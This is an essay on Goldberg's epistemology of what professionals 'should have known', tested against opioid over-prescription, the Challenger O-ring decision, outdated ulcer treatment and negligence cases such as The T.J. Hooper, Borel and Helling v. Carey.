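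Later writers used the letter as if it were strong evidence. Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 articles that had cited it by March 2017. Other letters that the journal published at about the same time had a median of 11 citations. Two reviewers independently judged how each article presented the letter. They found that 439 of the 608 articles (72.2%) used it to support the claim that patients who take opioids seldom become addicted, and that 491 (80.8%) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. One article, quoted by CBS News, described a group of pain patients as "literally at no risk for addiction".

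Careless citation alone could explain much of this, but citations rose sharply after Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a long-acting opioid, in the mid-1990s. Other research also shows that companies used such articles deliberately. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* (2024) traced 15 scientific articles through an archive of industry documents. It found them in 3,666 documents that supported five inaccurate claims, including that opioids are "rarely" addictive. Leung and colleagues note that OxyContin's manufacturer and three of its executives pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

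Companies also paid for teaching. *Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition and Opioid Marketing to Veterans* (2025) reports that industry-sponsored materials entered the curriculum of Canadian medical schools. The materials promoted long-term opioid use for non-cancer pain and played down the risks, and the lecturers did not fully disclose their financial ties to the companies. It also reports that the World Health Organization withdrew two publications on opioids and admitted that the industry had unduly influenced them. In the United States, according to *Pills and the damage done*, Purdue funded a 2007 training course on pain run by the American Medical Association, and speakers at all-expenses-paid seminars urged doctors to overcome their "opiophobia".

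This changed what doctors expected of one another, although industry was not the only influence. Many doctors sincerely worried that the profession left patients in pain, and a campaign urged them to treat pain as a "fifth vital sign" alongside measurements such as pulse and temperature. According to *At a Crossroads*, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, supported the campaign and issued standards that emphasised measuring and reducing pain. In 1996 a joint statement by two American societies of pain specialists gave opioids a role, even a first-line one, in treating chronic pain not caused by cancer, according to *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle*. Doctors also learned to reinterpret warning signs such as repeated requests for more opioids, which they could call "pseudoaddiction", meaning that the real problem was untreated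 pain. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that discussed this idea, none of which had tested it empirically.

Some people knew better. By 2003 the Drug Enforcement Administration, the US agency that polices controlled drugs, had concluded that Purdue's marketing understated the risks. Specialists who advised the drug company Janssen knew at least that the subject was awkward. When Janssen asked them at a 2001 meeting whether to discuss the abuse potential of its opioid patch, their answer was a "resounding and unanimous" no, according to a summary quoted in *Pharmaceutical industry use of key opinion leaders to market prescription opioids* (2024). Ordinary doctors also retained some caution. In an American audit described in *"Nonmedical" prescription opioid use in North America*, 74% of doctors had refused to prescribe a controlled drug because of concerns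 about addiction, diversion or misuse, although only 40% had formal training in identifying prescription drug abuse. Neither the citations nor the industry documents measure how many doctors believed that addiction was rare, and the audit suggests that many believed it was rare only among some patients.

Suppose a family doctor in 2000 prescribes OxyContin for a man's back pain, believing he is very unlikely to become addicted. Specialist societies agree with her, and colleagues might criticise her for withholding the drug. If what she should have known depends only on their expectations about this drug, she need not have known about the danger. A defender of Goldberg can reply that the profession still expects doctors to know the main risks of the drugs they prescribe. Her patient expects this too, and she cannot meet the expectation while believing that addiction is rare.

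If this general expectation requires her to have true beliefs about every serious risk, then doctors also fall short whenever a drug has a danger nobody has discovered, which is as unreasonable as the demands of Goldberg's imperious boss. If it requires her only to consult the sources that competent doctors consult, she has done enough, because the industry had influenced those sources before she read them. A more moderate requirement would be to check the evidence for any claim on which a patient's safety depends. The letter takes less than a minute to read, and its first sentence shows that the patients were in hospital. But family doctors did not expect each other to trace a claim in a lecture back to its source.

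Researchers do expect this of each other, at least for the works they cite. On this account, then, the researchers who misdescribed the letter should have known what was in it. That conclusion is harder to reach for the doctors who trusted them and wrote the prescriptions.

### Normalisation: the *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, made the boosters in segments, and a primary and a backup rubber O-ring were supposed to seal each joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that managers at NASA and Thiokol were slow to see that the joint's design was faulty, did not fix it once they knew, and eventually came to regard it as "an acceptable flight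 risk".

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that a mistake, not misconduct, caused the disaster. On her account, engineers repeatedly found a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew again. Each review started from the level of risk the previous one had accepted, so nobody had to decide to abandon the original standard, under which hot gas should not have damaged the O-rings at all.

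The standard for acceptable damage loosened over several years of flights. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a primary ring by about a twentieth of an inch, though the joint had still sealed. When erosion reappeared in February 1984, they reasoned from tests that a ring could lose even more material and still work, so they began to accept damage within limits. In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to that time, they found soot where gas had blown past primary rings. That April, a primary ring in another joint failed to seal, and gas eroded the backup as well. NASA responded in July with a formal constraint on further launches, but waived it for every flight through *Challenger*'s last.

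Each successful flight seemed to justify the previous decision. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that engineers' repairs, including changes to the putty that protected the rings, also seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. In an interview for Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". She notes in *System Effects* that many parts of the shuttle behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so ring erosion did not stand out as a warning. After the shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003, investigators found the same pattern with foam that broke off during launch.

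Thiokol's engineers saw the danger most clearly. In July 1985 one of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned his managers in writing that a joint failure could kill the crew. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports that 34 people in three locations held a telephone conference on the evening before the launch, when the forecast low was 22°F. Thiokol first advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. Its management then reversed that advice over the engineers' continued objections. According to the Presidential Commission, the people who made the final decision did not know about these objections or the recent history of the rings.

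The engineers' dissent is the main difficulty for Vaughan's reading. If some people inside the programme had been calling the joint dangerous for years, the erosion had not become normal to everyone. The Presidential Commission also found that NASA had rejected its own engineers' judgement that the design was unacceptable and had minimised the problem in briefings as it grew worse. Playing down a problem looks more like concealment than an honest mistake. Before Vaughan's book, many social scientists attributed the launch to groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to silence doubt. Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* mentions two of their reasons, that NASA staff were overconfident and that the engineers who objected came from an outside firm.

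In Vaughan's favour, the engineers lacked the data to show that the cold made the launch unsafe, and the managers were asking for the kind of proof that everyone had learned to expect from earlier reviews. Her explanation is more convincing for the years of gradual acceptance than for the final evening, when managers heard a direct warning and overrode it.

In late 1985, an ordinary NASA engineer who helped review the boosters might not have heard the Thiokol engineers' warnings. Such an engineer knew that the rings were eroding but not that the joint was unsafe to fly. His colleagues expected him to compare each flight's damage with that on earlier flights, and he did. Unlike the family doctor in 1995, he could not find a higher standard in the official guidance, because NASA had approved each waiver through its official procedure. If the standards of his practice are the ones his colleagues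 actually applied, the expectations-based account does not imply that he should have known the joint was unsafe.

The managers are easier to judge. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the Commission concluded that managers at Thiokol and at Marshall, which oversaw the boosters, knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. It also faulted them for not telling senior shuttle officials. Goldberg's account can support both criticisms, since officials who decide whether to launch are entitled to expect the managers below them to understand and report a known hazard. The astronauts were entitled to expect this too, even if they knew nothing about O-rings. But the astronauts relied in the same way on the engineer, whose colleagues had taught him to regard the damage as acceptable.

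## Which expectations are legitimate, and do the tests answer the objection?

The engineer who reviewed *Challenger*'s boosters did what his colleagues expected of him, and so did many of the doctors who prescribed OxyContin. Goldberg can reply that these expectations were not legitimate, and only legitimate ones count on his account. That reply works only if his conditions for legitimacy rule out these professions' standards and better ones take their place.

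### The five conditions

Goldberg concedes in *What we owe each other, epistemologically speaking* that he has no precise answer to the question of when a normative expectation is legitimate. His book *To the Best of Our Knowledge* nevertheless sets several conditions:

1. The practice is ongoing, or people recognise it as a practice.
2. People widely acknowledge its standards.
3. Nobody has seriously challenged it.
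4. Its standards tend to make the beliefs of the people it covers more reliable.
5. It is neither unfair nor immoral.

Jackie and Jill, the couple who leave notes on the refrigerator, pass all five tests. They have used the notes for years, both know their purpose, and neither has objected. Reading the notes gives each partner true beliefs about what the household needs, and the same is expected of both. If Jackie had never heard of the notes, or had told Jill last month that she was giving them up, Jill could not fairly complain about the milk. Goldberg compares expecting someone to know something with demanding that they act, since both require some authorisation. He also thinks the people involved must be aware of the practice to some degree, though perhaps not of all its features.

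Fairness has to be a separate condition on a legitimate practice. Habgood-Coote treats it that way in his review of *To the Best of Our Knowledge*, where all five conditions apply to the practice. On another reading of the book, the first three conditions make a practice legitimate and also guarantee that it is fair, while reliability is a further condition on the expectations it produces. But the first three cannot guarantee fairness, as one of Simion's examples shows. In many places, the expectation that women will carry most of the household burden long belonged to an ongoing practice with well-known standards that few people challenged, and it was still unfair.

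### Four professions

The table applies the conditions to the three historical cases and to an imaginary contested profession, in which a large share of members openly reject the standard the rest apply. Suppose half of all family doctors in the early 1990s had insisted on testing every ulcer patient for bacteria, while the other half thought acid-reducing drugs were enough.

| Condition | Slack (ulcers, about 1990) | Captured (opioids, about 2000) | Normalised (boosters, 1985) | Contested (divided doctors) |
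|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing or recognised | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Acknowledged standards | Met | Met | Met among reviewers | Not met on testing |
| No serious challenge | Mostly met | Mostly met | Doubtful | Not met |
| Makes beliefs more reliable | Depends on the comparison | Not met on addiction | Not met on the joints | Depends on who is right |
| Fair and moral | Unclear | Not met | Unclear | Probably met |

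The contested profession does worst on the second and third conditions, although it is the only one in which half the members demand the right thing. The captured profession passes both. Reliability is the most useful condition for catching poor standards, but in the slack profession the result depends on what we compare the standard with. A doctor who met the usual standard in 1990 knew far more about ulcers than someone without medical training, and could heal most of them for a while. That standard made doctors more reliable than no standard would have, but less reliable than one that also required them to learn what the new trials had found.

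Only the second comparison finds fault with a slack profession. But the existence of *some* better standard can't be enough, because any profession could ask its members to read a little more. In *Epistemic Practices*, Fleisher proposes a test between these extremes. He counts a practice as unacceptable if other rules would be significantly better at promoting truth, knowledge or understanding, and the practitioners are in a position to know this. By the early 1990s, doctors were in a position to know that looking for the infection was much better than ignoring it. The booster reviewers also had a better rule available, since the original design standard allowed no hot-gas damage to the O-rings.

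The reliability condition, with Fleisher's comparison added, rules out the poor standards in all three historical cases, but it does not yet show that any of these experts should have known better.

### What remains when an expectation goes

Let *X* be the set of expectations that people in a practice actually have, and *L* the set of legitimate ones. The conditions select *L* from *X*, so

*L* ⊆ *X*.

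Missing expectations are harder for Goldberg than corrupt ones because no condition can add to *L* an expectation that is not in *X*. Stricter conditions can only make *L* smaller, so a more demanding idea of legitimacy may leave experts with fewer duties. In the booster engineer's case, the conditions remove the expectation that he compare each flight's damage with the damage on earlier flights, but they do not replace it with an expectation that he ask why the rings are eroding.

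The loss is greater if the conditions apply to whole practices, as Goldberg's remarks about unjust practices suggest. Suppose the drug companies' influence made pain medicine unethical around 2000. Then nobody would have been entitled to expect a pain specialist to know a safe dose of morphine. Goldberg would do better to apply the conditions to each expectation separately, which would remove the expectation that doctors regard addiction as rare but keep the expectations about doses.

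Goldberg also has some room to argue that *X* is larger than it looks. Habgood-Coote explains that Goldberg distinguishes the explicit criteria for judging a performance from general background expectations, which people notice only when someone fails to meet them. The score sheets at a brass band competition may cover tone and lyricism without mentioning playing in tune, but a band that plays out of tune will not win. Expectations about the evidence that experts have are background expectations too. A doctor's colleagues may never have discussed whether she should read about ulcers, and still be shocked to learn that she has read nothing for twenty years.

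This probably describes many real family doctors in the 1990s, but not the lax community, where nobody would be shocked. Goldberg himself observes that people sometimes adjust what they demand of a group to fit what they predict of it, which suggests how a community could become lax. Patients who meet one outdated doctor after another may eventually stop holding any doctor to a higher standard. If doctors had a duty to know more only because patients demanded it, they will then have escaped that duty by neglecting it for long enough.

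One could also criticise the profession instead of its members. In a note to *Should have known*, Goldberg considers what to say when bins need emptying and no sanitation worker has seen them. He is tempted to say that the Sanitation Department itself should have known, but leaves the question open because it depends on how groups can know things. Patients could similarly expect medical organisations to notice important discoveries and tell their members. They could then criticise those organisations even when every doctor has met the local standard. However, the objection was that the *doctor* should have known, and a failure by her professional body does not show that she failed too.

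### When a challenge cancels a duty

The third condition makes sense for the notes on the refrigerator, because Jill cannot hold Jackie to an arrangement that Jackie has openly rejected. In a captured profession, however, the people best placed to challenge the standards may be the ones the industry pays, advises or trains. Janssen's specialist advisers, for example, did not even want to discuss the abuse potential of its opioid patch. The lack of a serious challenge may therefore reflect how complete the capture is.

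If a serious challenge is enough to make a standard illegitimate, a challenge can also remove a good standard. Suppose that after 1994 a maker of acid-reducing drugs had organised a serious campaign against the recommendation to treat ulcer patients with antibiotics. Doctors would then have had no duty to know the recommendation, even if the campaign's arguments were bad. Similarly, an honest reformer who attacked the profession's standards as too low could remove what little they required before her colleagues had accepted anything higher.

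If a campaign removed the entitlement of the doctor's patients, her duties would change, and her belief that stress causes ulcers would become justified again, just as the lawyer Lenny's belief did in Matheson's example when his clients dismissed him.

Goldberg could reply that only some disputes count, since Habgood-Coote describes the third condition as requiring no open questions about a practice's *propriety*. People who disagree about antibiotics are not questioning whether medicine is a proper thing to practise. This reply deals with most scientific disagreements, but it is less helpful when someone reveals that an industry has shaped a profession's training, because that does raise a question about propriety. Patients would then lose their entitlement just when they most needed doctors to check what they had learned.

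A challenge might instead suspend only the disputed expectation and leave those that both sides accept. In the divided profession, both halves expect doctors to recognise an ulcer, but only one expects them to look for bacteria. Suspending the expectation about bacteria would leave the lower standard in place, so the less demanding half would get its way simply by disagreeing.

A better amendment is to drop the third condition. If Jackie rejects the notes, the practice may no longer be ongoing, which the first condition already covers. In a profession, a challenge would matter only as evidence that a standard was unreliable or unfair. A badly argued campaign would then not change the doctor's duties, and a lack of challenge would not help to legitimize a captured profession's standards. However, the account would depend even more on the reliability condition, which has its own difficulty.

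### Is the reliability test circular?

Goldberg wants to explain epistemic standards by what people are entitled to expect of one another. A tyrant expects obedience, but that alone does not oblige his subjects to obey. So Goldberg has to say what makes a patient's expectation legitimate when the tyrant's is not, without assuming the epistemic standards he wants to explain. The fourth condition seems to assume such a standard. If an expectation is legitimate partly because it leads people to form beliefs reliably, it seems that people already ought to form beliefs reliably.

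Simion thinks Goldberg escapes a simpler version of this worry by explaining norms in terms of expectations. But that answer works only if Goldberg can first identify the right expectations, and the reliability condition makes it doubtful that he can.

The charge also extends to basic epistemic expectations. Goldberg derives these from the needs of cooperation, but the derivation assumes an interest in having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. A defender can say that this interest is an ordinary practical one. Two people moving a sofa want to know where it is because they want to move it, just as drivers want to avoid collisions before there is any rule about which side of the road to use. A critic will answer that such wants explain why people expect reliability, but not why they are entitled to it.

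Goldberg tries to fill this gap by arguing that exchanging information is rational only if people's expectations are legitimate. The argument starts from a claim about what it is rational to *do*, so it doesn't need to assume any standard for belief. This avoids the circularity, but only if the reliability condition also stays tied to practical needs.

 

If Goldberg keeps that tie, he still has to answer Simion's point that cooperation may require less reliability than knowledge does. If reliability matters for more than cooperation, because true beliefs about ulcers are better whatever people have settled for, then he again faces the charge of circularity. A critic could also ask why reliability may only remove expectations and not add them. If it is a reason why a profession may not insist on the stress theory, it also seems to be a reason to require its members to learn about the bacteria.

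Goldberg suggests another way to find the epistemic conditions on legitimacy, which is to work backwards from cases where we are confident that someone's belief suffers normative defeat. This is a reasonable way to discover what people's judgements have in common, but it cannot settle the case of the lax community, where the judgement itself is in dispute.

### Imperfect practices

Habgood-Coote doubts that we can learn much about real life from an account built on clear standards, unconflicted expectations and legitimate practices. He points out that actual practices often have conflicting or vague standards and are unfair and immoral. He would like to see the account applied to interdisciplinary science, public debate and "white ignorance", a philosophers' term for ignorance that racial injustice helps to sustain.

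Goldberg calls his libertarian community, and another that defers heavily to experts, "a bit cartoonish", and offers them as models for studying how values affect knowledge. He also insists that epistemologists should evaluate practices as well as describe them. But the complaint is partly about the evaluation. Every health service treats some patients unfairly, so if any unfairness made a practice illegitimate, no doctor would be answerable for what she failed to know.

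The fairness condition therefore needs a threshold, and *The Concept of Legitimacy* (Adams 2022) gives a reason for one. Adams thinks that people use the idea of legitimacy to deal with "bad boundaries". Practitioners constantly decide what counts as a vote, a class or a piece of science, and they can apply their rules faithfully while defeating the purpose of the practice. Calling something illegitimate is a way of keeping it out of the practice. On this view, a thing is a legitimate member of its kind if it meets the minimal standards that the purpose of the practice sets. An unfair health service can still be legitimate if it meets that minimum, even when one of its own standards does not.

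Gatekeeping of this kind depends on the people who do it. Adams describes how the nineteenth-century physicist John Tyndall campaigned against treating phrenology, the study of character from the shape of the skull, as a science. When a phrenologist was being considered for a chair of logic at Edinburgh, Tyndall and his allies persuaded the university to treat phrenology as a pseudoscience. Practitioners can also draw a boundary in the wrong place. Doctors who reclassified repeated requests for opioids as pseudoaddiction drew a new line between addiction and untreated pain, and a captured profession had little reason to question it.

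### Aims and rules

Adams's proposal relies on the purpose of a practice, but a purpose is not a rule. Benton argues that a practice can have standards in the sense of aims, which people can fall short of without breaking any rule. The professor who usually returns referee reports within a week has an aim, and she violates nothing when she misses it. Medicine likewise aims at health, but a doctor whose patient stays ill has not necessarily broken a rule. Goldberg answers that the standards of a practice must *require* the thing in question, but this does not meet Benton's main request, which is for an argument that the relevant standards are rules in the first place.

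Goldberg himself would not be content with aims alone. *Epistemic negligence* (Goldberg 2024) criticises the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who evaluates beliefs as performances, like an archer's shots. Goldberg agrees that this goes further than standard evidentialism, but argues that it still does not adequately explain negligence. A negligent expert has failed to meet an obligation, as well as missing a target.

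Fleisher offers a more direct way to tell a profession's standards from its habits. On his account, a rule is in force when the people in a practice accept it, even if they often break it, and they can show that they accept it by holding each other to it. Editors may be disappointed when the prompt professor is late, but they do not reproach her. Doctors do reproach a colleague who has never heard of the usual cause of a common illness. An outsider can therefore look at whether people reproach someone who falls short.

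This answers Benton's question but weakens the reply to lax expectations. If nobody reproaches the ulcer doctor, Fleisher's test implies that no rule of her local practice requires her to read. NASA's reviewers still had an official standard against O-ring damage, but they kept accepting departures from it, so it is doubtful whether the standard remained in force among them.

Adams describes a kind of rule that needs less support from what people have said or done. Professors must lecture loudly enough for students to hear, though no faculty handbook includes this rule. It is implicit in the idea of a lecture, and students can appeal to it the first time a professor speaks too quietly. If some duties follow from what a role is, a profession might have duties that its members have never thought to enforce. The remaining proposals suggest different sources for such duties.

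### The people who depend on the expert

The proposal closest to Goldberg's own account gives priority to the people who rely on an expert. His three conditions refer to "someone else", who need not be a colleague. If doctors expect too little of each other, their patients may still expect more. Similarly, the astronauts were entitled to expect the booster reviewers to know whether the joints were safe.

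Goldberg supports this with an example in which a government agency asks scientists to test a drug. Through no fault of their own, the scientists miss a concern that other well-known scientists have raised in the literature, and they announce that the drug is safe. Goldberg thinks the agency would not be justified in accepting their conclusion, though it might be blameless for doing so. He concludes that the scientists' own belief is also unjustified, even though their tests were otherwise good. The agency needed them to have dealt with the concern, whether or not anyone in their laboratory expected them to.

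But most people learn what to expect of experts from experts. Goldberg notes that professions tell the public what to expect by publishing their standards. A captured profession can therefore lower its patients' expectations along with its own, for instance by assuring them that addiction is rare. Patients also can't easily decide which standard is right when experts disagree. Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik have argued that a person has expert authority only if the public appraises them as an expert. Watson (2025) replies in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to adjudicate disagreements between experts. When doctors were divided over ulcers, for example, their patients could reasonably expect good treatment but could not tell which half of the profession was providing it.

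Dependants can also expect too much. Benton points out that people ought to know what they assert, and that a listener may properly complain "you should have known" even when there was no evidence for the speaker to find. Suppose a doctor in 1975 confidently tells her patient that stress caused his ulcer. He could later complain that she claimed to know something she did not. But nobody had yet shown that bacteria cause ulcers, so his complaint does not mean she should have known about them. She could have avoided the complaint by admitting that she was unsure.

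What patients would reasonably expect is a better guide than what they actually expect. To decide what is reasonable, we have to consider what was discoverable and what treating patients well requires, so we still need to look at the doctor's work.

### What the work requires

Some professional duties are easy to explain by the nature of the work alone. In many experiments, scientists have to use double-blinding, in which neither the subjects nor the researchers know who is receiving the treatment. Requiring anything similar of people forming beliefs in everyday life would be absurd. Scientists need this precaution because their work is supposed to produce results that others can rely on, and small biases can ruin it. If every researcher in a field abandoned blinding, the results would become less trustworthy, and the reason for using it would remain.

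The same reasoning supplies the expectation that the lax community lacked. The doctor has undertaken to treat ulcers, and she will keep failing if she does not know what causes most of them. The expectation holds even if no colleague or patient has thought of it. This reasoning also explains why Benton's aims sometimes produce duties, because nobody can seriously aim to treat ulcers while refusing to learn how.

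It is less clear how much an expert must find out personally. Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, reject the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's argument that it is improper for experts to assert what they know only at second hand. They argue that the division of labour in science makes such assertions frequent and inevitable. A family doctor likewise mostly applies what other people have discovered. This counts against requiring her to trace every claim in a lecture to its source, but it does not excuse her if she passes on something false.

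People can also disagree about what the work is for. The campaign to treat pain as a fifth vital sign appealed to a real purpose of medicine, and doctors who prescribed opioids could believe they were serving it. Treating pain well includes both relieving it and avoiding addiction, but the purpose of medicine does not determine how cautious each prescription should be. In the captured profession, the industry helped to decide how cautious doctors were.

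Adams accepts that rules always leave practitioners some discretion, and that a practice needs a new rule when this discretion starts to harm it. Medicine apparently left each family doctor to decide whether to check the evidence on addiction, and the results were bad, so it needed a better rule. Neither this conclusion nor the purpose of a doctor's work settles whether she broke a rule that her profession should have made.

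### Wider practices and common goals

Fleisher avoids relying on purposes alone by looking at the larger practices a profession belongs to. Cancer medicine is part of medicine, which is part of science, and a smaller practice may inherit rules from the larger ones. If family doctors have stopped expecting each other to follow research on ulcers, medicine as a whole may still require it. The expectation would then rest on a rule that people elsewhere in medicine actually accept, even though family doctors don't.

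Inheriting rules from a larger practice does not always correct lax expectations. Fleisher says that a smaller practice *may* take over rules from a larger one, and the larger one can be lax as well. In the opioid case, industry also influenced medical schools and professional associations. One would have to appeal to a still broader practice, science, which requires authors to represent their sources correctly. Under that rule, the researchers who misused the 1980 letter about hospital patients were at fault, but it is a rule for writing papers and does not obviously apply to a doctor choosing a prescription.

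Hannon and Woodard, in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, discuss norms that apply beyond any one profession. They defend the view that epistemic norms get their authority from being useful, which seems to imply that people may ignore the norms whenever it suits them. In one of their cases, Alexei finds strong evidence that his wife is having an affair. Believing it would end his marriage, so he convinces himself that she is faithful. This belief benefits him, but it still seems that he ought not to hold it. Hannon and Woodard reply that the norms serve collective goals. People make each other's testimony more trustworthy by coordinating on the same rules, and those rules still apply to Alexei even when breaking them benefits him.

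A profession may be related to the rest of society as Alexei is to his community. It would be convenient for doctors not to read about ulcers, but everyone has an interest in being able to trust what doctors say. This comparison is better than asking whether doctors and their own patients get along, but it doesn't settle which rules count. If they are the rules a society has actually adopted, a society whose doctors and patients are equally content with the stress theory has no rule against it. Hannon and Woodard write of an *appropriate* system of norms, which suggests that the adopted rules can be wrong. But if they can be wrong, what people expect no longer explains why the ulcer doctor should have known.

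Expectations may still play a smaller part, because the right rules depend partly on convention and not only on truth. Fleisher thinks that several sets of rules will usually promote knowledge well enough, and that a field has to settle on one so that its members can work together. He borrows an example from the philosopher Dogramaci of a rule that lets people infer Fermat's last theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, without a proof. The rule would never lead anyone to a false conclusion, but it is not rational to follow it, because people need to share steps they can all recognise as valid.

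The same could hold for professional knowledge. Doctors might keep up by reading journals, studying a yearly summary or following official recommendations, and local expectations can legitimately determine which, if each works well enough. If a profession adopts none of them, its members should at least know what they would have learned whichever adequate arrangement it had adopted. This departs from Goldberg's view, since the adequacy of the arrangements sets the minimum, and people's expectations only determine which adequate arrangement applies.

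By 1995, the ulcer doctor would have learned about the bacteria through any of the three ways of keeping up, so she should have known. In 1991, she would not have learned about them from official recommendations, so whether she should have known depends on whether waiting for those recommendations was adequate when patients' ulcers kept coming back. Anyone who adequately reviewed the shuttle's boosters would have asked why hot gas was reaching rings that it was never supposed to damage. The engineer might not have discovered what cold did to the joint, but he should have known that nobody understood the erosion well enough to call it safe. The family doctor who prescribed OxyContin in 2000 remains a harder case. Under an adequate arrangement, she would have either checked the evidence on addiction herself or relied on specialists who checked it honestly. Either way, she would have learned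 that the evidence was weak, but if the checking was the specialists' job, they were the ones who failed to do their part.

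## How have courts judged professionals whose whole profession fell short?

Courts have long dealt with professions whose standards are too low, mostly in negligence cases. Under negligence law, people who injure someone by failing to take reasonable care must compensate the victim. Defendants often reply that they did what everyone else in their profession does. A court can treat this professional custom, meaning what members of a profession usually do or know, as evidence of reasonable care, but a judge or jury can still find the custom inadequate. Or the court can treat custom as the standard itself. Professionals who follow it then cannot be negligent, so members of a lax profession are excused, as critics say they are on Goldberg's account.

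### Tugs without radios

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost the last barge in its tow. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had already taken shelter, partly because of the morning forecast. The evening forecast was worse, but neither tug received it. The only radios on board were the masters' own, and these radios did not work. The tugs' owner had not supplied any, and only one company on the coast did.

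In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a suitable radio cost little, was reasonably reliable and could warn a crew of dangers it had no other way to learn about. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that courts "must in the end say what is required."

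This famous passage is broader than the case required. Hand noted that the trade had no settled custom about radios, since some tugs had them and others did not. When some people in a trade have thought a device necessary, he wrote, a court can at least say that they were right and the others "too slack". The tug owners were therefore more like the divided doctors than the lax medical community. Under Goldberg's third condition, a serious disagreement about a standard may cancel the duty. Hand drew the opposite conclusion, because the careful minority had shown that the precaution was practical.

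### What an asbestos maker should have known

Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation from 1936 to 1969 and breathed asbestos dust throughout. He developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and then mesothelioma, a cancer. He died before his case came to trial. No manufacturer had warned insulation workers of the danger during his career. The companies he sued argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968.

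The evidence was against the companies. One expert testified that dozens of articles on asbestos and its effects had appeared before 1935, and the companies' own expert agreed that asbestosis was common knowledge in the 1930s. The companies relied on a 1945 study of naval shipyards that had found insulation work relatively safe. But 95% of the workers it examined had been in the trade for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes ten to twenty-five years or longer to appear.

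In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict for Borel's widow. It held a manufacturer to "the knowledge and skill of an expert", which at a minimum means keeping up with scientific discoveries. A manufacturer must also test its products and do research in proportion to the danger, not simply wait for others to warn of it. None of the defendants had ever tested how their insulation affected the people who installed it.

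The companies also argued that a product cannot be unreasonably dangerous if it meets the reasonable expectations of the contractors who buy it. The court rejected this because the companies owed a warning to the workers themselves. Borel and his colleagues believed that the dust "dissolves as it hits your lungs". If anything, their ignorance raised the standard for the manufacturers, since the law counted a product as unreasonably dangerous when it was more dangerous than an ordinary user would suppose.

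Borel won under strict liability, which generally does not require proof of carelessness. But the court explained that for a missing warning the test is much the same as in negligence, because a seller must warn only of dangers it could have foreseen. Yet the jury found two of the six companies strictly liable for failing to warn but not negligent. The judges called the inconsistency puzzling but let it stand. The case is therefore better authority on what an expert manufacturer should know than on whether it is at fault for not knowing.

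### A glaucoma test for younger patients

American courts long gave doctors more protection than they gave tug owners or manufacturers. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, reports that courts held doctors to the ordinary rule at the start of the twentieth century, but let them set their own standard as their social standing rose. A leading treatise called this a privilege "usually emphatically denied to other groups". Some courts still grant it. In 2017, Wisconsin's Supreme Court affirmed a decision that customary care need not be "scientifically tested or proven effective".

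The protection had exceptions even where courts accepted it. According to Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons*, a jury could find a customary practice negligent if medical experts testified that it was faulty, or if the mistake was obvious to anyone, such as a sponge left inside a patient. Neither exception seemed to apply to Barbara Helling's case.

Helling first saw the ophthalmologists Thomas Carey and Robert Laughlin in 1959, and they fitted her with contact lenses. Over the next nine years she came back repeatedly with symptoms that they attributed to the lenses. In October 1968 Carey measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found that she had glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. She was 32 and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for ten years or more.

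Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40 unless their symptoms suggested glaucoma. Carey testified that the disease affected about one in 25,000 people under 40 and two or three in a hundred over 40. The jury found for the doctors. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington reversed the judgment and held that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law, which left no question of liability for a jury. Quoting Hand, the court reasoned that the test was simple, cheap and harmless, that the damage from glaucoma was irreversible, and that the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as patients over 40.

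A formula that Hand proposed in a later barge case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), helps to show what the ruling depends on. A person should take a precaution when

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose we value the loss of Helling's sight at $1 million. With *P* at 1/25,000, the doctors should have tested patients like her if doing so cost less than $40 each. A quick pressure reading might well pass, as long as it leads to no further costs.

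Critics argued that it does. Peizer reports that the instrument sometimes scratches the cornea, that raised pressure does not always mean glaucoma, and that normal pressure does not rule it out. Campos-Outcalt and Carmichael (1981), in *New Perspectives on Glaucoma Screening*, wrote that about one in ten people with raised eye pressure has glaucoma. They concluded that pressure tests were justified as screening only when combined with visual field tests. Among younger patients, who rarely have the disease, an even larger share of raised readings would presumably be false alarms. *B* therefore has to include the cost and worry of following up false alarms, which the court left out when it said that the test involved no judgement.

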